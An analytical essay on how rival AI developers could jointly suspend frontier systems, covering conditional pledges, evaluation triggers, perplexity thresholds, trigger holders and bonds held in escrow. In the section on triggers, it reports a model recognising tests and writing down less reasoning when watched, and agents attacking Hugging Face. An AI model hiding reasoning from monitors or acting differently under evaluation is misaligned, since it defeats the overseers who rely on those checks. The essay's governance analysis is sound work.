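Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract gives people a reason to sign even if they expect too few others to do so. The organiser promises every signer a small sum if the contract fails for lack of signatures. Suppose a company would lose L = 10 in a halt and values the averted harm at D = 50, and the contract needs every named company to sign and pays each signer 1 if it fails. If all the others sign, the company gets 40 by signing and nothing by refusing. If another company refuses, it gets 1 by signing and nothing by refusing, so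 signing is better whatever it expects the others to do. Tabarrok's essay *Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017) cites an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which such contracts increased the provision of public goods.

This remedy is weaker than it looks for AI companies. The organiser has to know roughly how much each party values the result. When he doesn't, and the values are spread evenly, Tabarrok's own calculation for a large group has the contract succeed only half the time. The payment also attracts companies that don't want a halt. The hypothetical company with L = 10, D = 2 and a reputational gain of b = 1 was willing to pledge insincerely as long as the chance of a joint halt was below 1/8. With a failure payment of 1, it signs whenever

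8p < (1 − p) + 1,

which means whenever p is below 2/9. Its signature then says even less about what it wants. Somebody also has to fund the payments. The builder of a toll bridge can cover them out of his profit, but the organiser of a shutdown has none. And a company that has signed can still cheat, unless it also stands to lose something like a deposit.

### Pledges about pledges

The mayor simplifies the problem by counting participants from outside the group. Companies without a mayor can get some of the same effect by making each pledge depend on the other party's pledge rather than on what the other party ends up doing, as Kalai and colleagues require. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who always fights, or a flexible one, who settles with another flexible lawyer and fights a tough one. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither does better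 by switching. Neither side has to wait for the other to concede first, because each lawyer already knows which type the other is.

Michaël Trazzi first demanded that DeepMind halt if the other companies agreed to halt too. The demand didn't specify whether a conditional agreement from a rival would count. If it would not, each company would wait for another to agree unconditionally, and no pledge would take effect.

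Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) offers a way to settle that question. In its model, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. Both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise cheats, so both cooperate. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program cheats, and the player who switched ends up worse off than if he had kept the shared text. Applied to suspension, this means Birch would promise to switch off at a set hour if Alder and Cedar had signed the identical promise, and the text would state that a conditional signature counts.

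Tennenholtz's approach is fragile. If Cedar's counsel changes one comma, the texts no longer match and nobody stops. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) proposes a program that cooperates with some small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program would do when faced with it. If two such programs meet and the probability is 5%, each simulates the other in a chain that ends in cooperation after 20 steps on average. Against a program that never cooperates, it cooperates only 5% of the time. It doesn't need identical wording, only a way to work out how the other side would behave. But the 5% is the equivalent of a company being willing to go first, and I doubt any board would accept even a one-in-twenty chance of shutting down alone.

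Tennenholtz, and Kalai and colleagues for two players, prove that devices like these can sustain any outcome in which each player does at least as well as it could if the others did their worst. Both a joint halt and everyone carrying on qualify, so the theorems show that a halt is possible but give little indication of whether it will happen. In the preliminary paper *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) claims that a protocol designed for the purpose can always reach an efficient outcome. If that is right, it matters who writes the form the companies sign. The theorems also rely on punishing whoever deviates. The only punishment in these pledges is that the others keep running their systems, which does not deter a company that never wanted a halt.

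### What people do with conditional promises

Andreas Reischmann, an economist at Heidelberg, tested the largest-group rule on 195 people, mostly students, in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (2015). They played in fixed groups of five for 20 rounds. Each round, every player received 10 points to keep or invest in a common project, and each investment earned 6 points for every member of the group. An investor therefore lost 4 points by investing, while the group as a whole gained 20.

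Some groups played the ordinary game, in which each player chose whether to invest. The others played the Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism, in which each player picked a number from 0 to 4, meaning "I will invest if at least this many others do", or 5, meaning "I will not invest". A computer then found the largest group of players whose conditions would all be met if they invested together, and invested for them.

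In 15 of the groups, everybody knew that all five members gained from the project. In the other 24, each player had a one-in-five chance of gaining nothing, and only that player knew whether they gained. The table shows the share of players who invested over the last ten rounds, counting only those who stood to gain.

| | Conditional promises | Ordinary game |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows that all gain | 93% | 60% |
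| Some may gain nothing, and only they know | 81% | 53% |

Groups with a member who gained nothing started at lower rates but reached the same high rates as the other groups from about the tenth round. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, attribute the success to risk-free promises, because a player who promises to invest only if all four others do can never end up investing alone.

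The results are encouraging, but they apply only partly to AI companies. A computer carried out the promises, so nobody could sign and then cheat, and the stakes averaged €11.55 a person. The most serious problem is that the conditional groups did no better than the ordinary ones in the early rounds and pulled ahead only with practice, whereas a joint suspension might happen only once. Companies could perhaps get some practice by posting and revising their pledges on a public register for a few months before any took effect.

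Free riding also persisted. If four players each pledge to invest only if at least three others do, and the fifth refuses to invest at all, the four invest and get 24 points each while the fifth gets 34. None of the four gains by withdrawing, because the other three would then not invest either. In the groups with hidden values, investment collapsed in the final rounds, partly because some players tried to withdraw from an arrangement that needed all of them.

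### 270 votes and 44 states

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact shows how pledges can depend on a threshold. It is a set of identical American state laws that award each member state's presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote. The laws take effect only once the member states together hold at least 270 electoral votes, a majority (Washington Examiner, *Spanberger’s Virginia joins the campaign to end the Electoral College*, 2026). Virginia's accession in April 2026 brought the total to 222, from 18 states and the District of Columbia (Michigan Public, *Virginia joins a national effort to ensure only popular vote winners*, 2026).

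Any combination of states can supply the missing 48 electoral votes. *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes*, published by the compact's own campaign, National Popular Vote, lists five states with 61 votes between them, so the compact could still reach 270 if one of the smaller ones refused. The compact governs an election only if it is in effect in states with 270 votes on July 20 of that year.

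The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, by contrast, lists 44 states by name and enters into force only when all of them have ratified it. The United States signed but never ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Although most of the world's states have ratified the treaty, it is still not in force. Each of the 44 is in Cedar's stricter position of waiting for everyone, and several are in Dogwood's.

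The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact doesn't need every state, because states with 270 electoral votes decide the presidency whatever the others do. A nuclear power that stays outside a test ban, however, can go on testing. An AI suspension falls between the two, because a company that stays outside leaves some of the danger in place and also attracts customers. The size of both effects depends on how large the company is and how capable its system is.

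That favours a weighted threshold over a list of names, for example developers that together handle 90% of paid requests to frontier models. Heitzig and colleagues similarly prefer conditions on totals because they are simpler and easier to satisfy than conditions on individual parties. But somebody would have to count the requests, and the weights would have to be fixed as of the day the list closed, because customers could move to a holdout within hours of a shutdown, while electoral votes change only once a decade.

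### The researchers' walkout

Under a 2026 proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, individual employees would each promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each of the frontier laboratories sign the same statement. The proposal leaves both numbers open and provisionally lists seven laboratories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signers could take a holiday or unpaid leave, or turn up and refuse to do anything except safety work.

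The pledge would not suspend any deployed systems, because chat services and agents can run for months without the researchers developing their successors. To suspend running systems, a similar pledge would have to recruit the engineers who operate them, and a company could probably replace those engineers or reassign their work faster than it could replace its leading researchers.

The statement's wording avoids the circularity, though. The condition is that others "sign this statement", so a signature counts even though it is itself conditional, and nobody has to wait for a colleague to leave first. A website would publish each laboratory's tally without naming the laboratory, and would reveal the signers' names only if every laboratory reached the threshold.

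The threshold is the weak point, because the walkout requires N signatures at each of the seven laboratories, so a shortfall at any one would block it. The author illustrates the tallies with 27, 98 and 125 signatures at three unnamed organisations. If only those three were involved and N were 50, 250 people would have signed and nobody would walk out. If N were 25, all 250 would go, but losing 25 researchers might hardly slow a large laboratory. The two Chinese companies on the list are the most likely to fall short, since the author expects their staff to face government scrutiny as well as the risk of dismissal. The author asks whether a version without them would be worthwhile.

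The proposal would be better if it let each signer state how many laboratories must reach N, say five of the seven, and then applied the largest-group rule to the answers. It also needs dates. People who leave a laboratory are supposed to revoke their pledges, so a tally could reach N one day and fall below it the next, after some signers had already walked out. Signers on H-1B visas who lost their jobs over the walkout would have 60 days to find a new sponsor.

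## Triggers, and the third parties who decide when they are met

The companies could all stop on a date they choose in advance, but then they would stop whether or not anything was wrong. If the suspension is to start when a danger appears, somebody has to decide when it has appeared.

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett first worked out the idea in detail in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Their trigger is a model failing an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping someone develop a biological weapon. ARC Evals, a testing group, had examined versions of GPT-4 and Claude before release and judged them not dangerous enough to worry about, but nobody had settled what developers should do if a later model failed.

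Suppose Alder's newest model fails its evaluation. Alder stops training it and holds back similar models. Alder or a third party then notifies Birch and Cedar, which stop work on similar models of their own, even if those models haven't failed an evaluation. During the joint pause, Alder isolates the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards, and the others do the same where necessary. Work restarts once the models reach a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett suggest setting higher than the danger threshold that triggered the pause.

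They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who does the testing and who makes the others stop.

| Version | Who runs the evaluations | How rivals learn of a failure | What makes them pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers, outside testers or both | Published results | Public pressure and whistleblowers |
| Agreement among developers | An auditor | The developer tells them | Contractual penalties |
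| One shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor tells them | Contracts with the auditor |
| Legal duty | An auditor | The regulator tells them | Fines and investigations |

Alaga and Schuett regard the voluntary version as a stopgap. They doubt that developers would sign a binding agreement with each other, and a company that did sign could still pay the penalty and continue. They favour the shared auditor for now and a legal duty eventually. Working through an auditor may also reduce the antitrust risk, which is greatest when rivals negotiate directly.

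Under the shared auditor, Birch has to pause when the auditor tells it to, whether or not Cedar obeys. Birch's promise is therefore an if-then commitment, with a trigger that all the companies share. Competitors' choices matter earlier, at signing, because Alaga and Schuett expect developers to accept such an auditor only if their main competitors do too. Companies that sign on those terms don't have to watch each other when it is time to pause, but they give up the right to keep running their systems if a rival cheats.

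Most of the scheme concerns training and the release of new models. Running systems come up in one short passage, where Alaga and Schuett write that developers should also "restrict access" to similar models they have already deployed. They don't say whether that means closing a service or limiting it, and they leave this step out of their comparison of the four versions. They also note that restricting access is impossible for open-weight models.

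Birch and Cedar would have to give up much more if the scheme covered deployed systems, because they would be turning away paying customers over a test of somebody else's model. They would want to know exactly which models count as similar, and Alaga and Schuett leave that open. An auditor would also have to keep testing after release, because the version of GPT-4 that outsiders examined was not the version OpenAI released, and developers keep updating models that are already in use. Alaga and Schuett suggest that an auditor could compare the tested and released versions' answers to secret questions, or have the cloud provider check a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters.

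### What should set off a suspension

A failed evaluation can stop a system before it hurts anyone, if the evaluation works. Developers can train a model to pass the tests without making it safer, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), GPT-6 Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

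A pledge to suspend a model only if it fails testing would have left Astra running, because Astra's test was inconclusive. Requiring suspension unless evaluators can vouch for the model would close this gap, but a company would then have to suspend its model whenever the science of testing fell behind, as it already has, judging by Astra.

A real incident, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, is harder to dismiss than a forecast of what a system might do. But an incident trigger works only after harm has occurred, and the company responsible may be the only one that knows about it. The parties can also agree on the facts but dispute their importance, as Anthropic and the US government did over the Fable jailbreak. A pledge that relies on incidents therefore needs a measure of severity, such as a sum of money or a number of organisations breached.

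A majority vote among the companies needs no measurement, and it could respond to a danger that no one had thought to test for. But the voters are competitors. If five companies vote and only the two strongest systems would have to stop, the other three can vote them offline and take their customers. Alaga and Schuett see the same temptation with tests, since a developer that is behind might trigger a pause to catch up, and a leader might trigger one to hold others back. A rule that a company may vote only if its own system would also stop removes the temptation to vote competitors offline while staying online.

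A capability threshold is met when a measurement passes a limit the companies agreed on in advance. It is less open to argument than an incident or a vote, but only if the measurement tracks the danger.

### Perplexity as the shared measure

On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a number in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Language models work through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next one. If a model gives the token that actually comes next a probability pᵢ at each of N positions, then

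log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

Lower scores are better. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half every time would score ln 2, or about 0.69. The middle column of the table converts Pachocki's figures into the typical probability given to the right token, assuming the usual natural logarithms. OpenAI measured the original figures on its own internal code.

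| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative ability in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

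Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, using perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Eight days later Altman and Brockman, in *People must remain in control of the future*, supported using perplexity "alongside other evaluations" and said the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on how well people can monitor the models. They conceded that applying the standards would take some judgment.

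Pachocki's proposal would limit development but would not switch off anything already in use. Like Altman and Brockman's text, it named neither a first limit nor anyone to do the checking. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that it also set no date. According to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal did not explain how to measure the milestone.

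Pachocki himself listed four problems with perplexity. Laboratories train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. The score doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It ignores advances made after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. And nobody knows how low it can go, because text is partly unpredictable. As models approach that floor, smaller gains in perplexity will correspond to larger jumps in ability, so equal steps between limits would become steadily more dangerous.

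Missing later advances is the most damaging of these problems. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had much the same perplexity score despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI made most of its progress in that period through methods that perplexity doesn't capture, such as training models to reason at length. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

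The problem of comparison looks easier to solve. Within days, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could do this because OpenAI gave it permission and both companies split text into tokens in the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, said that other laboratories would need different test data and a score per byte of text, which doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens.

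For deployed systems, perplexity seems more useful for deciding which models a suspension covers than for triggering one. A model's pretraining score doesn't change during deployment, so it can't show that something has newly gone wrong. But it could give a rough answer to a question Alaga and Schuett left open, which is what models count as similar. If a model that scored 0.76 failed an evaluation, the pledge could cover every model that scored 0.78 or lower on the same data, with a separate test for models whose strength comes from later training.

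### Cooperation when the danger point is uncertain

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, reports experiments in which groups had to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold. When players knew where the threshold was, fear of crossing it made cooperation "virtually assured", even if they were unsure how bad the consequences would be. Cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold was.

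As a hypothetical example, suppose ten developers must together throttle their systems by 50 units to prevent an accident in which each would lose 20, and each developer loses 1 for every unit it throttles. If they all know that 50 units are needed and each is contributing 5, a developer that backs out saves 5 but loses 20 because the accident is no longer prevented, so it stays in.

Now suppose the required total is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Each unit lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point, which is worth 0.2 to the developer that gives it and 2 to all ten developers combined. Giving a unit costs that developer 1, so nobody gives any. If the range is only 45 to 55, each unit beyond the first 45 lowers the chance by ten points, which is worth 2 to its giver, so cooperation is worthwhile again. In this example, cooperation stops being worthwhile for individual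 developers once the range is wider than 20 units.

Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted a dividing line of this kind and found that players' behaviour changed sharply around it. Other experiments had similar results. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when players knew the exact threshold, and groups did especially badly when players didn't know the probabilities of the possible thresholds. Groups did better if members signalled early that they would contribute and shared the burden fairly. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a review of this research together with new work on warning signals, finds that an uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold. When the threshold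 is uncertain, players tend to pledge less than they propose and then contribute less than they pledged.

These were laboratory games about hypothetical emission cuts, and companies differ from students. The results still suggest that Anthropic and its rivals need to agree only on where the danger begins, not on how bad an AI catastrophe would be. A trigger such as "unacceptable risk" doesn't specify that point. Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 is narrow enough to look promising, but he only expects new abilities to appear there and doesn't claim that the danger starts there.

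Writing a precise number into a pledge makes the trigger clear but doesn't resolve uncertainty about where the danger begins. A company that believes the danger begins beyond that number will still want to exceed it. A precise trigger therefore needs a penalty, so that crossing it leads to a loss everyone can predict.

### Who holds the trigger

When a company decides for itself whether its trigger has been met, outsiders can't tell whether it has acted. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* made this complaint about Anthropic's six-week delay in training, noting that nobody outside had seen the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to begin. The blog still believed there had been some delay, because the company had described it in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Liability to investors was thus a weak substitute for an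 auditor.

An outside auditor can apply the same tests and the same threshold to every company. But its decision could cost developers billions, and Alaga and Schuett doubt that developers would give a single organisation that much power unless its tests left little room for judgment. An auditor also holds secrets that thieves want, and it is unlikely to protect them as well as a top laboratory can.

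A regulator can compel a company to stop, and it answers to elected governments. But a regulator captured by the industry it oversees might never declare the trigger met. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries tend to acquire the regulation that governs them. A regulator can also act too quickly. The Commerce Department took Fable offline by private letter and has not published the evaluation it relied on.

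Amodei's plan would embed evaluators in each company, where they could see internal use of a model that an auditor testing the public service would miss. According to the Indian Express, they would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess whether models are aligned. Amodei gave them no authority to halt anything. That authority would give companies another reason to restrict the evaluators' access, which Zvi says already falls short of what the companies promised. It seems better for the evaluators to report to a separate trigger holder, who decides whether the trigger has been met.

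Every trigger holder also needs reports it can trust. Zvi doubts that risk reports would be hard to game. He claims that Anthropic already has one safety framework written for California's law and another that it treats as the real one.

A contract could protect auditors from liability for honest errors but not for bad faith, and require them to publish their reasons so that others can tell the difference. If companies could sue an auditor for the revenue lost to any false alarm, auditors would be reluctant to raise one, but complete immunity would give them little reason to be careful. A company that ignores an alarm should have no such protection. Under the liability rules that Amodei wants to keep, running a system after an auditor had called for a halt would be strong evidence of carelessness.

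### One key or several

Several trigger holders can share the decision to call a halt. Suppose there are three, and each has a 5% chance of calling for a halt in a year with no real danger and a 20% chance of missing a real danger. If they err independently, the chances of a false halt and of a missed danger depend heavily on how many of them must agree.

| Holders needed for a halt | False alarm | Missed alarm | Holders a company must win over to block a halt |
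|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 14.3% | 0.8% | 3 |
| Any two | 0.7% | 10.4% | 2 |
| All three | 0.01% | 48.8% | 1 |

If all three holders must agree to a halt, each has a veto, so a company needs to capture only one to block it. If any one of them can act alone, blocking a halt is very difficult, but a single dishonest holder can force one.

The choice depends on how the cost of a false alarm compares with that of a missed one. Let q be the chance of a real danger in a given year, and let F and M be the rates of false and missed alarms. With L for lost income and D for averted harm, as before, the expected annual loss is

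(1 − q) × F × L + q × M × (D − L).

With L = 10, D = 50 and q = 10%, the loss is about 1.3 if one holder can act, 0.5 if two must agree and 2.0 if all three must, so requiring two is best. Once D rises above roughly 137, letting one holder act becomes best, because a missed alarm then causes so much loss that frequent false alarms are worth tolerating.

The calculation assumes that the holders err independently, which they probably would not, so it makes all three arrangements look better than they are. If all the holders rely on the same evaluations, a model that recognises the tests will fool all of them. Separate holders are useful only if they look at different evidence. For example, an auditor could run tests, an embedded evaluator could read internal logs and a government agency could collect incident reports.

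The formula also leaves out some harms of false alarms. Alaga and Schuett worry that people who have sat through several needless pauses may ignore a justified one. Customers who have twice moved their agents to another model during a suspension might not come back.

### The Iran deal's snapback

The best-known trigger that one party can set off alone comes from Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Nations lifted sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. If Iran cheated, Russia or China could veto an ordinary Security Council resolution to restore the sanctions.

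Resolution 2231 avoided this by making the return of sanctions the default. Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the mechanism in August 2025. Russia and China voted for a resolution to continue the sanctions relief, but it failed, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Both countries disputed the legality of this but could not veto it.

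A suspension pledge could copy the design. If any one holder gave notice, the covered systems would go offline at a set hour unless all the holders agreed to let them run. Thirty days would be far too long for a running system, given that Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to take down Fable. A pledge might therefore require throttling at once and full suspension a few days later.

The comparison is imperfect because the states that sent the notice in 2025 were restoring sanctions on Iran, not on themselves. A company that sent one would also shut down its own product if the pledge covered it, which should discourage frivolous notices. Using the mechanism can also end the bargain it was meant to protect. Iran had stated in the agreement that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments, and a company forced offline by another's notice might likewise quit the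 pledge once its system was running again.

The United States tried to use the snapback of UN sanctions in August 2020, two years after it left the Iran nuclear deal. It argued that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Most of the Security Council disagreed, and the other members carried on as though no sanctions had returned. A pledge among AI companies should therefore state when a signatory loses the right to send a notice, including whether it loses that right if it leaves the pledge or secretly keeps its own system running.

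## The temptation to cheat, and bonds and escrow as a remedy

Once its rivals have suspended their systems, a company has more to gain from running its own, because customers have fewer alternatives. It could defect by serving those customers openly, or by secretly running the system for its own staff and a few clients. One remedy is a bond, money that each company hands over before the suspension and loses if it cheats. A neutral party holds the money in escrow and pays it out only under conditions agreed in advance.

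### How large a bond has to be

Suppose a joint suspension lasts T days, and a company that secretly keeps running gains g for each day it does so. Let p now stand for the chance that the others find out. If they do, it happens after d days (the detection lag), and everyone restarts. The cheater then loses its bond, B, and also loses v for each remaining day, where v is what a day of joint suspension is worth to it minus the income it gives up.

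With probability 1 − p, the company cheats to the end and gains gT. With probability p, it gains only gd and loses both v(T − d) and the bond. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

(1 − p) × gT + p × (gd − v(T − d) − B) ≤ 0,

which rearranges to

B ≥ gd − v(T − d) + gT(1 − p)/p.

The term gd is what the cheater earns before the others notice. The next term lowers the bond, because a company that values the joint suspension already loses something when the suspension collapses. The last term compensates for the chance that cheating goes unpunished, and it grows quickly as p falls.

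The table gives the smallest bond that deters cheating from the first day if g is $50 million, v is $5 million, and the suspension lasts 90 days. These numbers are invented.

| Chance that the others find out | Bond if they need 30 days | Bond if they need 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $2.325 billion | $1.225 billion |
| 50% | $5.7 billion | $4.6 billion |
| 20% | $19.2 billion | $18.1 billion |

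Making detection more likely lowers the bond more than making it faster does here. Raising the chance of discovery from 80% to 90% lowers the bond by $625 million, while each day cut from the detection lag lowers it by $55 million.

The formula does not account for cheating late in the suspension. A company that starts cheating on day 60 can collect $1.5 billion before the others notice on day 90, when the suspension is ending anyway. If discovery is certain, the formula gives a bond of only $1.2 billion, which is too small to deter this. Once the chance of discovery passes about 91%, late cheating is more tempting than early cheating, and the bond has to be at least gd/p. The escrow also has to outlast the suspension by at least the detection lag, so in this example no company should get its money back before day 120.

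The bond is mainly there for what outsiders can't see, such as internal use and private sales, since public access is easy to check.

### What Anthropic could afford

Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the three months to September 30, 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, which took the figure from the amended share prospectus. That is about $184 million a day, so the invented $50 million corresponds to secretly keeping a little over a quarter of the business. The $2.325 billion bond equals about 13 days of revenue, and the $5.7 billion bond about 31.

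Anthropic could afford either bond. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September (Nolan, 2026). When its share sale closed in November, the extra shares that the underwriters bought from the company raised about $12.2 billion more before fees, over twice the larger bond (Anthropic, 2026). Even if g were Anthropic's entire daily revenue, the formula would give a bond of about $9.4 billion at an 80% chance of discovery and $21.8 billion at 50%.

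No AI company has announced a bond, deposit or escrow arrangement to back a promise to suspend or slow anything. A shortage of cash doesn't explain this, at least for the richest laboratories.

However, revenue is an incomplete guide to g, because income statements don't show the value of secret internal use. Financial Express also reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September. So the bond matters most for secret internal use, where both g and p are guesses.

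### Hostages and deposits

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that although people usually want to keep their options open, someone who can't bind himself can't make a promise that others will believe. He imagined a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim sincerely promises silence, but the promise is worthless, because once free he will have every reason to break it. He can make it credible by giving the kidnapper something to hold over him, such as a confession to a crime of his own.

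Schelling also suggested splitting a large bargain into small steps, so that nobody gains much by cheating on any one step. A 90-day suspension could become nine suspensions of ten days, each renewed only if everyone had complied. That helps if the companies can detect cheating within ten days. If detection took 30 days, the suspension would be renewed three times before anyone noticed the cheating.

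In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) applied the idea of hostages to trade between companies. He distinguished credible threats, by which one side seeks an advantage, from credible commitments, in which both sides act to safeguard the relationship. He observed that both appear mostly where companies have made specialised investments they can't undo. AI laboratories fit that description well. Anthropic, for example, has committed to about $895 billion in spending, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure.

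The person who holds a hostage can also be tempted to keep it. Williamson illustrated this with a king who loves his two daughters equally. The king does better to offer the plainer one, because the king who receives her will be less inclined to keep her. A good hostage is precious to its owner but of little use to its holder. Cash is useful to a rival who holds it, which is the main reason for putting it in escrow.

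The closest thing to a ready-made design is the deposit mechanism in Gerber and Wichardt (2009), *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*. Everyone who would benefit from a shared project first pays a deposit. If all of them pay, anyone who then fails to contribute the agreed share loses the deposit, and the rest get theirs back. If anyone refuses to pay the deposit, the others get theirs back and the players are where they started.

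The five-player game that Reischmann used to test conditional promises shows how a deposit can remove the temptation to cheat. If all five players invest, each gets 30 points, but a player who keeps his 10 points while the other four invest gets 34. If he must forfeit a deposit of 5 points for not investing, he gets only 29, so investing becomes the better choice. Paying the deposit also makes sense for anyone who expects the others to pay, because otherwise the group is likely to end up with 10 points each. A player who doubts the others risks nothing by paying, since he gets his deposit back if any of them doesn't pay.

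Gerber and Wichardt prove that, with suitable deposits, it is stable for everyone to pay the deposit and then contribute in full. Nobody has to pursue a free rider afterwards, because the deposit has already been paid. But the deposit must exceed what a player saves by not contributing, and every player must pay it, so a holdout such as Dogwood could block the suspension.

The mechanism also works only if contributions can be seen, and this is where AI companies differ most from the players in it. A bank can confirm a payment into a common fund the same day, but no single check can prove that a company left a model switched off for 90 days.

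### Who holds the money, and what releases it

The escrow holder should have no stake in the outcome, which rules out several obvious candidates. Google and Amazon have the money and the expertise, but they sell computing power to Anthropic while competing with it. It would be odd for the American government to hold Alibaba's deposit, or for the Chinese government to hold OpenAI's. A bank in a third country is more plausible, provided that it has nothing to decide. The trigger holder would rule on compliance, and the bank would pay on its written notice.

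That party needs a rule for cases where the evidence is inconclusive. If it returns the bond unless someone proves cheating, a company that hides its cheating well gets the money back. If it keeps the bond until the company proves compliance, honest companies may never get the money back, because nobody can prove that a model wasn't running anywhere. A workable compromise is to require the company to hand over specified records, such as chip logs, electricity readings, invoices from cloud providers and signed statements from the managers in charge. A company that withheld any of these would forfeit part of the bond, even without proof of cheating.

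Access to the evidence is an obstacle for whoever rules on a bond. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, but according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Redaction may be reasonable in a public report, but an escrow agreement would have to guarantee that whoever rules on the bond sees the unredacted evidence.

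Errors also limit how large the bond can be. In the invented example, the whole suspension is worth vT = $450 million to a company that keeps its word. If e is the chance of wrongly losing the bond, signing stops being worthwhile roughly when e × B exceeds $450 million. With a bond of $2.325 billion, that happens at an error rate of about 19%, but with the $19.2 billion bond needed when the chance of discovery is 20%, it happens at only about 2%. Inspectors who miss most cheating would therefore have to make almost no false accusations. I doubt that such inspectors exist, so large bonds can't replace decent detection.

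The companies also have to decide who receives a forfeited bond. Paying it to the rivals compensates those who lost income by keeping their promise, but it also gives them a reason to make false accusations. Paying it to a fund for safety research removes that reason but leaves the rivals uncompensated. Splitting the bond seems sensible, with the rivals' share kept below what the suspension is worth to them.

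### When a company would rather pay

A bond can fail to deter a company that expects to gain more from cheating than it expects to lose. If cheating turns out to be worth $60 million a day rather than $50 million, the $2.325 billion bond is too small, and the company can expect a profit of $420 million after allowing for the chance of forfeiting. It can then treat the forfeit as a fee for continuing to run its system. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in a single quarter, so a bond set in spring could be too small by autumn. The companies could tie the amount to each signatory's latest quarterly revenue and state that paying the forfeit doesn't end the duty to switch off.

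No such adjustment would help if a company thought its survival was at stake. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company that believes a few months' lead will decide who wins would weigh the bond against its entire value, about $1.5 trillion in Anthropic's case, rather than against $50 million a day, and no bond it could raise would be large enough.

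A bond may not deter a company near bankruptcy. The company may not have the cash, and if it borrows the money, the lender bears much of the loss. Its owners may not care about forfeiting assets they are about to lose anyway, while a secret head start might rescue them. Its other creditors would also fight for the money in court. Suspension itself can push a company toward bankruptcy. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that Anthropic's revenue depends largely on use while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, and that slower growth than expected could strain its finances and raise the risk of default. Ninety days without any revenue would cost Anthropic about $16.6 billion at its recent rate, seven times the smaller bond.

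A promise to pay later would be weaker still. Zvi reports that Anthropic's debt is rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. An insurer could guarantee the payment instead, and its premium would show how likely it thought cheating was. But the insurer would want to inspect the company first. Anthropic has also told investors that it may not be able to insure itself adequately against legal claims, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

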